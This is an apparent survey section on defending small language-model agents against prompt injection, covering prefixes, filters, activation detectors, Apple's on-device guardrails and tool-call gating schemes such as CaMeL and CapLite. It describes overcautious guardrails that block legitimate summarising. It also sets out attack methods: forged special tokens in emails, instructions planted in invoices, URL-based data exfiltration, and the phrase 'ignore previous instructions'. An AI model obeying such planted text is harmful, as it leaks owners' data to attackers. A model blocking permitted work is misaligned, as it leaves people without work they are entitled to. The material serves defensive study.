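A chat model's input contains special tokens that mark where the system prompt ends, where the user's message begins and where the model's reply should start. The server normally adds these tokens, but each one can also be written as ordinary text, and some servers for locally run models convert that text into the real token wherever it occurs, including inside an email.

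An attacker could use this to end the user's message in the middle of the invoice and start a fake system message containing the instruction to forward the bank's email. Training on an instruction hierarchy wouldn't help, because the instruction would appear to have the highest authority, and the training teaches the model to follow such instructions.

OpenClaw removes the written forms of these tokens from external content before the model receives it. It covers the formats of Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. According to OpenClaw, OpenAI and Anthropic already clean requests this way on their servers, so the extra step matters mainly for people who host a model themselves. Small local models are more exposed than cloud models in this respect, but the weakness comes from the serving software and would affect a 70-billion-parameter model on the same server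 equally.

Ordinary code removes the special tokens, so the removal works even if the model follows instructions badly. OpenClaw describes it as closing one specific bypass. An instruction in plain English contains no special tokens, so it passes through unchanged.

### Learned prefixes

A developer who can run an open model's weights but doesn't want to change them can search for a better prefix by calculation. DefensiveTokens, which Sizhe Chen and other researchers behind SecAlign proposed in 2025, does this with a method called prompt tuning. A model turns each token of its input into a vector, known as an embedding, before processing it. Prompt tuning adds a few extra vectors at the start of the input and adjusts them by training, without requiring them to match any real word. If $P$ stands for these vectors, training lowers the loss

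$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid P, x)\big]$$

This is the loss from supervised fine-tuning, except that the model's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed and only the prefix $P$ changes. In the training data, some inputs contain planted instructions, and the correct answer ignores them. An app can leave the prefix out when it handles only trusted text.

In *A Cross-Lingual Security Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Small Language Models*, Fuziwara Filho, de Aguiar and Traina tested whether such a prefix works in languages it wasn't trained on. For each of three small models, they trained five vectors on 45,000 Brazilian Portuguese questions from patients to doctors, half of which contained an injection in Portuguese. They then planted injections in 4,375 other questions and translated the injections into four more languages. Each injection told the model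 to reply with a phrase such as "Hacked!", and they counted an attack as successful if part of that phrase appeared in the answer. The table shows the attack success rate before and after adding the prefix.

| Language of the injection | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4 Mini (3.8B) | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 18.4% → 3.9% | 53.6% → 18.5% | 99.6% → 3.5% |
| English | 9.9% → 1.2% | 67.0% → 15.4% | 99.2% → 1.7% |
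| Spanish | 4.5% → 0.5% | 61.1% → 26.0% | 44.3% → 0.2% |
| French | 5.7% → 3.3% | 47.3% → 16.3% | 48.2% → 3.4% |
| German | 1.2% → 0.1% | 44.7% → 18.4% | 47.1% → 0.4% |

Before the defence, Qwen2.5 7B, the largest of the three models, was the easiest to inject in Portuguese and English, and Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest, was the hardest in every language. With the prefix, Qwen became about as resistant as Llama. Llama's prefix is five vectors of 3,072 numbers each, or 15,360 numbers in total, while the model has 3 billion parameters. If such a small addition can reduce successful attacks this much, the models must already have had most of what they needed to ignore the injections. Phi-4 Mini improved much less than the other two, probably because of how Microsoft trained it, since it is close to Llama in size.

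The results in other languages may look slightly better than they are. A model that obeyed a German injection but translated the phrase into Portuguese would not count as compromised, because the check matched only the German word. More importantly, the test used the same seven styles of fixed attack as the training. Fuziwara Filho and colleagues didn't try attackers who adapt to the defence, and such attackers broke Meta-SecAlign, which changes far more of the model. They also didn't measure whether the prefix made the medical answers worse.

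### Filters in front of the model

A filter checks the input separately and either blocks it or passes it to the model. The simplest kind searches for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", which takes almost no compute but fails when the attacker rewords the phrase. A more flexible filter converts the text into a vector and measures its distance from the vectors of known attacks, so it can catch paraphrases but not new kinds of attack. A classifier, such as the one in LiteLMGuard, learns from examples to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

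Jaiswal and colleagues tested the first two kinds on the same 74 adversarial prompts they used for the system prompt. The phrase filter was the weakest of the five defences, with attacks still succeeding about 42% of the time against Llama 3.2 3B and over 30% against Gemma 3 1B. With the vector filter, the success rates for the larger models were about 25% to 30%. Having the model answer several times and taking the safest majority left the success rates for Qwen3 1.7B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B at about 13% to 15%, but it multiplies the time and energy a phone needs for each request.

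The most successful defence was to have a second model read the finished answer and block it if it was harmful. With this check, attacks succeeded about 9.5% of the time against Llama 3.2 1B and never against DeepSeek-R1 1.5B or Qwen3 4B. In the earlier jailbreak test, however, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B had resisted nearly everything and Qwen3 4B had completed nothing, so their results are little evidence of how well the check works. Running a second model can also double the time to answer, and a laptop that barely holds one model may not have room for another.

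Like refusal training, this check would miss the forwarded email. To catch it, the checker would have to compare the call with what the owner asked for.

Filters also block harmless text by mistake, and even a low error rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 emails, one of which contains an injection, and its filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless emails. Even if the filter catches the attack, it also blocks about 100 harmless emails. An owner who keeps missing legitimate emails will probably turn the filter off.

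### Detectors that read activations

A detector can avoid the cost of a second model by using calculations that the small model makes anyway. GUARD-SLM works in four steps:

1. The model processes the prompt once, as it would before answering.
2. The detector takes the activations of the last token at one chosen layer. By that point they contain information from the whole prompt.
3. A classifier compares them with activations from prompts that it has already seen, both harmless and malicious.
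4. If the new prompt looks malicious, the program returns a refusal. Otherwise, the model continues from the calculations it has already done.

The classifier is a support vector machine, which decides by similarity to selected training examples. It measures the similarity between two sets of activations, $u$ and $v$, as

$$K(u, v) = \exp\big(-\gamma\,\|u - v\|^2\big)$$

The value is 1 when the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\gamma$. Mia and colleagues collected 94,320 prompts to study these activations, of which 52,000 were harmless.

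On Llama 2 7B, GUARD-SLM reduced the success rate of eight of the nine kinds of jailbreak to 0% and the ninth to 0.7%. It added no tokens and took 0.43 seconds on average, compared with 1.12 seconds for the safety reminder and 38 seconds for the slowest method tested, which runs altered copies of the prompt. Some of that speed presumably comes from blocked prompts, which the model doesn't have to answer.

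The near-perfect results probably overstate the protection. Mia and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on the same nine kinds of attack, though the harmful requests differed. They leave adaptive attacks to future work. Anyone with the model's weights, which are public for an open model, could search for a jailbreak whose activations look harmless.

One reason Mia and colleagues give for the detector is that small models are more vulnerable than large ones, but their measurements only partly support this. On average, the nine attacks succeeded more often against Llama 2 7B than Llama 2 13B (43.8% vs. 32.7%), but less often against Vicuna 7B than Vicuna 13B (55.3% vs. 63.9%).

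GUARD-SLM screens for jailbreaks, so it might miss a polite instruction in an invoice. A similar detector for prompt injection seems possible, because activations usually distinguished real requests from quoted commands in *Readable Before Actionable*. The detector would have to check the fetched email too.

### Apple's on-device model

Apple combines several of these defences around a small model that it ships in its operating systems. In 2025 it opened this model, which has about 3 billion parameters, to other companies' apps. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for developers, describes four layers of protection:

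- Apple's own filters, called guardrails, block harmful content in both the input and the output. They check instructions, prompts and tool calls.
- The app developer writes safety rules into the "instructions", which serve as the system prompt. Apple trained the model to obey these over the prompts that follow.
- The developer controls how users' text enters the prompt. An app can pass it on directly, combine it with a prompt of its own, or offer only a fixed list of prompts.
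- The app adds protections for its own purpose, such as an allergy warning on generated recipes or a list of forbidden words.

Apple tells developers never to put untrusted text into the instructions, and concedes that safety instructions are "not bulletproof". It has also used such instructions in its own features. AppleInsider reported that an early test version of macOS 15.1 contained prompts instructing the model not to hallucinate or produce objectionable material.

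Layers help because an attack has to get past all of them. For one filter and one model,

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{filter misses}) \times P(\text{model obeys} \mid \text{filter misses})$$

As a hypothetical example, if a filter missed 20% of attacks and the model obeyed 30% of those, 6% of all attacks would succeed. But the model could obey far more than 30% of the attacks that get past the filter if those are also the ones it is most likely to obey.

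The security company CyCraft tested Apple's model in June 2025, on a MacBook running the first beta of macOS 26. *A First Look* (2025) defines an injection as a user message that tries to override a safety policy in the system prompt, so the results cover only direct injection. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack worked, and attacks blocked by the guardrails counted as failed. The table gives the share of 196 injections that failed and a score for resistance to 2,280 jailbreak prompts, where 100% means complete resistance.

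| Model | Injections that failed | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model, with guardrails | 70.4% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.5% | not given |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 69.5% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 92.9% |

Apple's lead over Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-nano is about two injections, too small a difference to be meaningful in a sample of 196. The more informative result is that a 3-billion-parameter model and its filters matched a cheap cloud model. The gap between the two columns matters most for the capacity explanation. Apple's guardrails stopped most of the jailbreaks before the model wrote anything, yet nearly 30% of the injections worked. A filter for harmful content has little to detect in a message that merely contradicts the developer's rules.

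CyCraft also tested Apple's advice to write important rules in capital letters. After GPT-4o-mini rewrote the safety policies with their key terms in capitals, the share of injections that failed rose from 70.4% to 76.0%. That is about 11 more out of 196, so some of the gain could be chance. The change is easy to try, but roughly a quarter of the attacks still worked.

Later that year, researchers at RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, built a stronger attack. They combined a method for making the model follow an attacker's instructions with a way of disguising text from the filters. According to RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, the attack worked on 76 of 100 random prompts. This rate can't be compared with CyCraft's, because CyCraft used a fixed list of attacks, while RSAC designed one to defeat Apple's layers together. RSAC's result shows that the multiplication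 above is unreliable when an attacker designs for both the filter and the model.

In RSAC's demonstration, the model insulted the user. RSAC argues that an attacker could also have manipulated any data the app could reach, such as health records. It used the number of App Store reviews to estimate roughly that between 100,000 and 1 million people had vulnerable apps, and it found no sign that criminals had used the attack. RSAC informed Apple on 15 October 2025, and Apple strengthened its defences in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. As Fox News notes, Apple hasn't described every change, so it is unclear whether the model, the filters or both became more resistant.

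Apple could fix the problem for all apps with one system update, much as a cloud company can, although owners still had to install it. As far as RSAC could determine, Apple's control over the system also prevents apps and users from reading the model's weights. This makes it harder to prepare attacks in private than with an open model, although RSAC still succeeded.

The guardrails have also blocked too much. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, one developer called them censorship. An Apple employee apologised for the false alarms and suggested a setting that relaxes the guardrails when an app summarises content such as news articles. Apple later adjusted the guardrails in iOS 26.4 to reduce false positives. Summarising other people's text also exposes an app to indirect injection, so apps may run with the weakest filters where attackers can most easily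 plant instructions. Relaxing the filters may do little to weaken protection against injection, since they mainly screen for harmful content.

Apple has since replaced the model that CyCraft and RSAC tested with two new on-device models, which it says it built in collaboration with Google. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, and runs only on Apple's more powerful devices. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* (2026) says that Apple distilled both from Google's Gemini models and dates their release to autumn 2026. The older test results may not apply to the new models.

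Apple says its new models went through supervised fine-tuning, several stages of reinforcement learning and safety training in many languages, and that native speakers took part in the red-teaming. Apple also kept guardrail models for individual languages. It evidently treats filters as an addition to safety training, even for a model with 3 billion parameters. This doesn't fit the explanation that small models rely on prompts and filters because they have no room for safety training.

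Apple also treats prompts and filters as secondary defences for agents. Crosley's *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection* summarises a 2026 session in which an Apple security engineer advised developers to start with deterministic protections, which apply the same rule whatever the model does. The engineer advised them to then add defences that work only some of the time, such as safety instructions.

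## Checking tool calls outside the model

Tool-call gating adds a check to the code that runs a model's tool calls. The check can allow a call, block it or ask the user. It examines only the tool and its arguments, so an attacker can't get past it by rewording the invoice. Apple's engineer recommended starting with this kind of deterministic protection. In principle, it works as well with a badly trained model as with a well-trained one, but in several of the more elaborate designs, the model writes the rules that the code enforces.

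### Permissions, sandboxes and confirmation

The simplest gate is an allowlist, a list of the tools an agent may use. If an assistant only summarises mail, its developer can leave out the sending tool. The model may still try to follow the line in the invoice, but the program has no function to run. OpenClaw's *sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* describes groups of tools that an owner can switch off together. To make an agent read-only, the owner denies the group that runs commands and the tools that write or edit files.

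An allowlist is only as restrictive as the tools on it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out that "find", a standard command for searching files, can also run code on the files it finds. They recommend giving the agent a version that only searches. Interpreters such as Python are harder to restrict because they run any code they receive. OpenClaw therefore has a setting that requires approval for code written directly into an interpreter command, even when the interpreter is on the allowlist.

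A sandbox limits what a command can reach. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes one for Claude Code. The user chooses which files and network domains commands can access, and the operating system enforces that limit on every command and any process it starts. A sandbox would do little for the email assistant, because its sending tool is allowed to send data outside the sandbox. In an article for SC Media, an employee of the security company Sophos makes the same point about any tool or password an agent needs for its work, and adds that most agent software leaves sandboxing off by default.

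User confirmation covers the case that a sandbox misses. Before sending anything, the program can show the owner the recipient and the text. This works only if the owner reads them, and Anthropic warns that people who repeatedly click "approve" may start to pay less attention. Some attacks are also hard to spot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a hijacked coding agent that adds a reference to a malicious package in the code, so that the user installs the package when the program fails to build.

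SC Media describes the Agents Rule of Two, a rule of thumb that an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. The email assistant does all three. Without the sending tool it would do only two, but many owners want an assistant that can reply.

OpenClaw instead suggests having a reader agent with no tools summarise untrusted content for the main agent. The main agent, which can send mail, then never sees the invoice itself, but a free-text summary could still contain the planted line. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues restrict what the reader may return. In one of their examples, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file could at worst be wrongly counted as one.

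Another option is to choose a new allowlist for each request. In AgentDojo's tool filter defence, a model picks the tools it needs before it reads anything untrusted, and the program removes the rest. Xu and colleagues tested it on eight open models, seven of them small. Attack success fell from 16.9% to 3.0%, while the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 37.4% to 31.2%. The filter can't help when the owner's task needs the same tool as the attack, such as when the owner asks the assistant to read one email and send another.

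### Planning before reading

More elaborate designs also restrict how the agent uses its tools. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model lists its tool calls before it sees any untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The model plans to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. An instruction planted in the calendar can't add a tool call or change the recipient, though it can change what the email says.

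In 2023, Simon Willison proposed a stricter separation called the dual-LLM pattern. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model with no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without seeing their contents.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on this by having the privileged model write a program. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL's interpreter tracks where each value came from and applies security policies before every tool call. If an address came from the invoice, a policy can forbid sending private mail to it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that even CaMeL doesn't provide a sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code.

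Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT also have a model write something that code enforces.

| Defence | What the model writes | What code enforces |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A program for the task | Policies on where each value may go, written by people |
| Progent | A privilege policy, meaning rules about allowed tools and arguments | Blocks any call that no rule allows |
| IPIGuard | A dependency graph of the planned calls | Runs only the planned calls and extra ones that just read |
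| DRIFT | Constraints, meaning an expected sequence of calls and a checklist of arguments | Compares each call with both, and a model judges some deviations |

*Progent*, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025, a different group from the one behind EASE), lets the policy change during a task. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. When the list turns out to require posting a summary to a chat service, the model proposes a broader policy. A solver, which settles logical questions exactly, checks whether each update broadens or narrows the agent's permissions. Narrower policies take effect at once, but broader ones need approval.

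On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though Shi and colleagues automatically approved every broader policy to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so reviewing them might not tire the user much.

*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets the model leave some arguments in its graph blank and fill them in from later tool results. If the user and the attacker both want to make a payment, the model may fill in the attacker's account number. To prevent this, IPIGuard gets the model to respond to the planted instruction with a separate call, which never runs, and then returns a fake result so that the instruction appears finished. With GPT-4o-mini, attack success fell from 27.2% to 0.6%.

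*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses looser constraints. The program allows unplanned calls that only read, and a model decides whether unplanned calls that write or send fit the user's request. Another model removes planted instructions from tool results. With GPT-4o-mini, fixed constraints alone reduced attack success from 30.7% to 2.1%, but they also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 63.6% to 43.2%. Allowing deviations from the plan raised this share to 58.5% but also raised attack success to 5.4%. The full system, which adds the model that removes planted instructions, reduced attack success to 1.4%.

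These tests mostly used large cloud models. An and colleagues caution that IPIGuard needs a model that plans reasonably well, so it may not suit weaker ones.

### The four defences on small models

Xu and colleagues tested whether small models can write these programs, policies, graphs and constraints well enough to protect themselves. They ran each defence on the same 15 open models, most of them small, that they had tested without a defence, with each model filling every role. They compared the results with those of CapLite, their own design, in which the model writes no rules. The table gives averages over all 15 models, and each attack success rate covers 13,935 attempts on AgentDojo.

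| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 50.2% | 16.66% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 40.6% | 4.85% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 35.7% | 3.12% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 34.9% | 1.54% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 27.2% | 0.14% | 20 | 93,700 |
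| CapLite | 28.1% | 29.0% | 0% | 0 | 17,100 |

All the defences helped on average, but attacks still succeeded against 14 of the 15 models with Progent, 13 with IPIGuard and 11 with DRIFT. DRIFT stopped every attack on the other four models, but they completed fewer than 10% of their tasks with it, so they were safe mainly because they did very little. On Llama 3.1 8B, the number of successful attacks rose from 33 without a defence to 38 with Progent and 71 with IPIGuard. IPIGuard's fixed steps may have helped a weak agent complete calls that it would otherwise have got wrong.

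In their developers' own tests, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT each prevented at least 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, they prevented 71%, 81% and 91%, respectively. Results within the Qwen3 family don't support the explanation that small models lack the capacity to write good rules, since Progent reduced successful attacks by 56% on the 1.7B model, 78% on the 8B model and 53% on the 32B model. With Progent in place, the 32B model still had the most successful attacks of the three, because larger undefended agents in this family are easier to attack.

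The comparison may also understate the protection Progent gives a careful owner, because Xu and colleagues may have kept the setting that approves every broader policy automatically.

### Why a bad policy is more dangerous than a bad program

Suppose the owner asks for a summary of today's mail, and the model writes a Progent policy that allows the sending tool with any recipient. When the model later follows the instruction in the invoice, the code checks the forwarding call against the policy and allows it. The code is working correctly, but the policy is its only information about what the owner wanted. If the model instead leaves out a tool that the task needs, the code blocks legitimate work. Xu and colleagues found both kinds of error. Progent's policies let attacks through on nearly every model, yet they also blocked between 25% and 77% of the write and send calls that agents attempted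 under attack.

With CaMeL, the model writes its program before it sees the invoice. A correct program fetches the messages, gets the quarantined model to summarise them and shows the result. If the program contains a syntax error, the interpreter stops and the model tries again, up to ten times. If it still fails, the owner gets no summary, but the program doesn't forward the bank's message because it contains no call to the sending tool. If the model did include an unnecessary call to that tool, CaMeL's human-written policies could still block it.

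Xu and colleagues describe the difference as one between artifacts that determine what is allowed and artifacts that determine what runs. IPIGuard fits neither group neatly. Its model also finishes the graph of tool calls before reading anything untrusted. But the model then fills in missing arguments from untrusted text, and no code checks those values. Fixing the calls in advance gives limited protection unless something other than the model also checks where they send data or money.

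CaMeL fails more safely, but it still leaves many tasks unfinished. With eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of attempts ended without a program that could run. For Granite 4.2 8B the figure was 68%, because the model returned no code. In tests by Xu and colleagues, CaMeL more than halved the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, although *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes it as keeping task performance comparable on AgentDojo. Cheap cloud models also lose some performance. Li and colleagues found that, under attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 35.4% of its tasks with CaMeL and 48.3% without a defence.

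### A request that succeeds in CapLite

CapLite takes its rules from an agent's tool descriptions. If a tool's name and description begin with verbs such as "get" or "search", code classes it as read-only. Verbs such as "send" or "pay" mark it as a write tool. If neither kind of verb appears, CapLite blocks the tool. Code also identifies the authority arguments, which determine whom or what a call affects. These include recipients, amounts, file identifiers and web addresses, but not the text of a message.

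Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send Anna the meeting notes on a web page, and gives the page's URL and Anna's full email address. An attacker has edited the page to say that the notes should go to a different email address.

1. The planner, a call to the small model, sees the owner's request and the tool descriptions. It commits to one write call, an email to Anna's address, and leaves the text of the message blank.
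2. The reader, another call to the same model, fetches the page. The attacker's line is now in its input, and the model may well obey it, but the reader can only use read-only tools. It can't even fetch a page on the attacker's website, because the owner didn't give that address.
3. The binder fills in missing arguments other than free text. It chooses from values that code has found in the tool results, and can't write a value of its own. Here it has nothing to do, because the planner copied Anna's address from the request. If the planner had left the recipient blank, code would have removed the attacker's address from the choices, since the owner never stated it. A separate component, the composer, writes the message from the notes.
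4. The mediator, which is ordinary code, checks that no argument is missing and that the recipient exactly matches an address in the request. It does, so the email goes to Anna.

Let $q$ be the owner's request, $W$ the set of write calls that the planner committed, $G(q)$ the set of values stated in the request, and $U$ any values that the owner has confirmed. For any write call $w$, CapLite guarantees that

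$$w \text{ runs} \;\Rightarrow\; w \in W \;\text{ and }\; a \in G(q)\cup U \;\text{ for every authority argument } a \text{ of } w$$

In the invoice example, the owner asks only for a summary, so a correct plan has no write calls and $W$ is empty. The bank's message stays where it is, whatever the model does after reading the planted line. Even if the planner wrongly included a call to the sending tool, that call could not send anything to the attacker's address.

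Xu and colleagues tested eight models with parts of the design removed to see which parts are necessary. Without the mediator, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded. When the planner could add write calls after reading the tool results, 53 succeeded, because some attackers' goals used values that the owner had also mentioned.

CapLite carried out at least one write call in 24.4% of the tasks under attack, about as often as CaMeL, so its zero isn't just the result of never acting.

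### A request that stalls

Suppose the owner asks the assistant to send the notes to Anna but doesn't give her address. The reader can look up the right address, but it appears only in a tool result. The binder therefore has no permitted value to choose, so CapLite asks the owner to confirm. An undefended agent would probably use the address it found without asking.

Nobody answered these questions in the main tests, so each one counted as a failure. Unanswered questions were the main cause of 84 of CapLite's 1,046 failures when there was no attack, and the undefended agent completed 41 of those 84 tasks. In one of these tasks, the user referred to a chat channel without naming it. When Xu and colleagues simulated a user who supplied the name, CapLite finished the task after a single confirmation.

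Accepting any record that matches the owner's words would avoid many of these questions, but attackers could exploit it. Xu and colleagues tried a version that accepted a file or calendar event if its name matched the request. Attacks that planted a record with the same name succeeded in 23 of 103 attempts. A developer could perhaps make an exception for a contact list that only the owner can edit.

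### The price of CapLite and its gaps

Agents with CapLite completed 29.0% of their tasks under attack, compared with 50.2% for undefended agents. Confirmation requests account for little of this gap. In 43% of the failures without an attack, the planner had left out a write call that the task needed or committed to the wrong one. CapLite also can't repeat a step for each item it finds, such as paying every bill in a folder, because it fixes its write calls before it sees the items.

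CapLite reduces task completion most in the most capable small models. Under attack, Qwen3.5 9B completed 84.4% of its tasks without a defence but only 33.2% with CapLite. Qwen3 1.7B completed few tasks even without a defence, and its share fell only from 14.2% to 13.4%. CapLite isn't always the best choice for a small model. Gemma 4 12B, which usually writes programs that run, completed 55.5% of its tasks under attack with CaMeL, compared with 42.0% with CapLite. No attack succeeded with either defence, but CaMeL used more than twice as many tokens.

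CapLite leaves message text unprotected. The attacker can't choose who receives the notes, but the planted line could make the composer add a false account number to them. Anna might trust the number because the notes came from the owner. Injected text can also change dates and times.

Prompt injection can also manipulate the agent's final answer. One of AgentDojo's attacks only requires the agent to include a certain sentence in its answer. Xu and colleagues left this attack out of their success rates because it involves no tool call. When they tried it on Gemma 4 12B, the model repeated the planted sentence with CapLite, Progent and IPIGuard, but not with CaMeL, whose privileged model never reads the text that contains the attack.

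All these results come from one benchmark, on which Xu and colleagues compared their own design with rival defences they had adapted to small models. The guarantee about write calls follows from how CapLite works, so it should hold in other settings if the code is correct and classifies the tools properly. The utility figures may not hold in other settings. When Li and colleagues tested defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, GPT-4o-mini with CaMeL completed none of the tasks. Like CaMeL, CapLite commits to its actions in advance, so it could have similar trouble.

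### OpenClaw's advice on small models

OpenClaw recommends the newest and best available model for any agent that can run tools or reach files and networks. It advises against smaller or older models for agents with tools or for inboxes that receive untrusted mail. If an owner must use a small model, OpenClaw recommends read-only tools, a strong sandbox, minimal file access and strict allowlists. It also advises turning off web search, page fetching and the browser unless the owner tightly controls what the agent reads. It considers small models usually fine for chat with trusted input and no tools.

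The advice about the web is important because a read-only tool can still leak data. An agent that fetches a page sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and an attacker can get the agent to add private text to that address. Xu and colleagues tested this attack on eight models. It worked in 85 of 168 attempts on undefended agents and in 69 with IPIGuard, which treats reading as safe. It never worked with CaMeL or CapLite.

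OpenClaw bases its advice on the claim that smaller models are "markedly easier to steer". The measurements support this when small models are compared with the most resistant cloud models, as in the tests on industrial documents. OpenClaw also says that, within a model family, more capable models were more robust in the public contest. That is true of the three Claude models it lists, but Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and robustness across the whole contest, which included no small models.

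OpenClaw's claim about size could lead an owner to choose the wrong model for a laptop. Without a defence, Gemma 4 12B was far easier to attack than the smaller E2B. An owner who switched from the E2B to the 12B for security, and relaxed the permissions because the new model was larger, would be much less secure. OpenClaw's advice on permissions is sound for models of any size, and probably matters most for an agent capable enough to carry out an attacker's instructions.

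### What still depends on training

A gate makes the model's training irrelevant to an action only if the model can't change the rule that forbids it. If an assistant has no sending tool, or if CapLite's mediator checks every recipient, the attacker can't receive the bank's message by email even if the model obeys every instruction it reads. Either restriction gives a model with 2 billion parameters and no safety training the same protection as the best cloud model. When the model writes the rule itself, as in Progent, the protection depends partly on the model's training, though approval by a person can remove that dependence.

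Training still affects everything the gate permits, including whether a summary repeats the attacker's claims and whether a message to the right person contains false information. The model's general ability, which also comes largely from training, determines how many of the owner's tasks get done. CapLite limits the damage when a model plans poorly, but it can't add the steps missing from the plan.

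Gating is therefore most useful alongside training. Shi and colleagues tested Progent with Meta's SecAlign-70B, a model already trained to resist injection. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time without Progent and 0.3% with it. SecAlign-70B is also a large model, and CaMeL, Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT were designed mainly for large cloud models, which is evidence against the claim that developers use gates because small models lack safety training.
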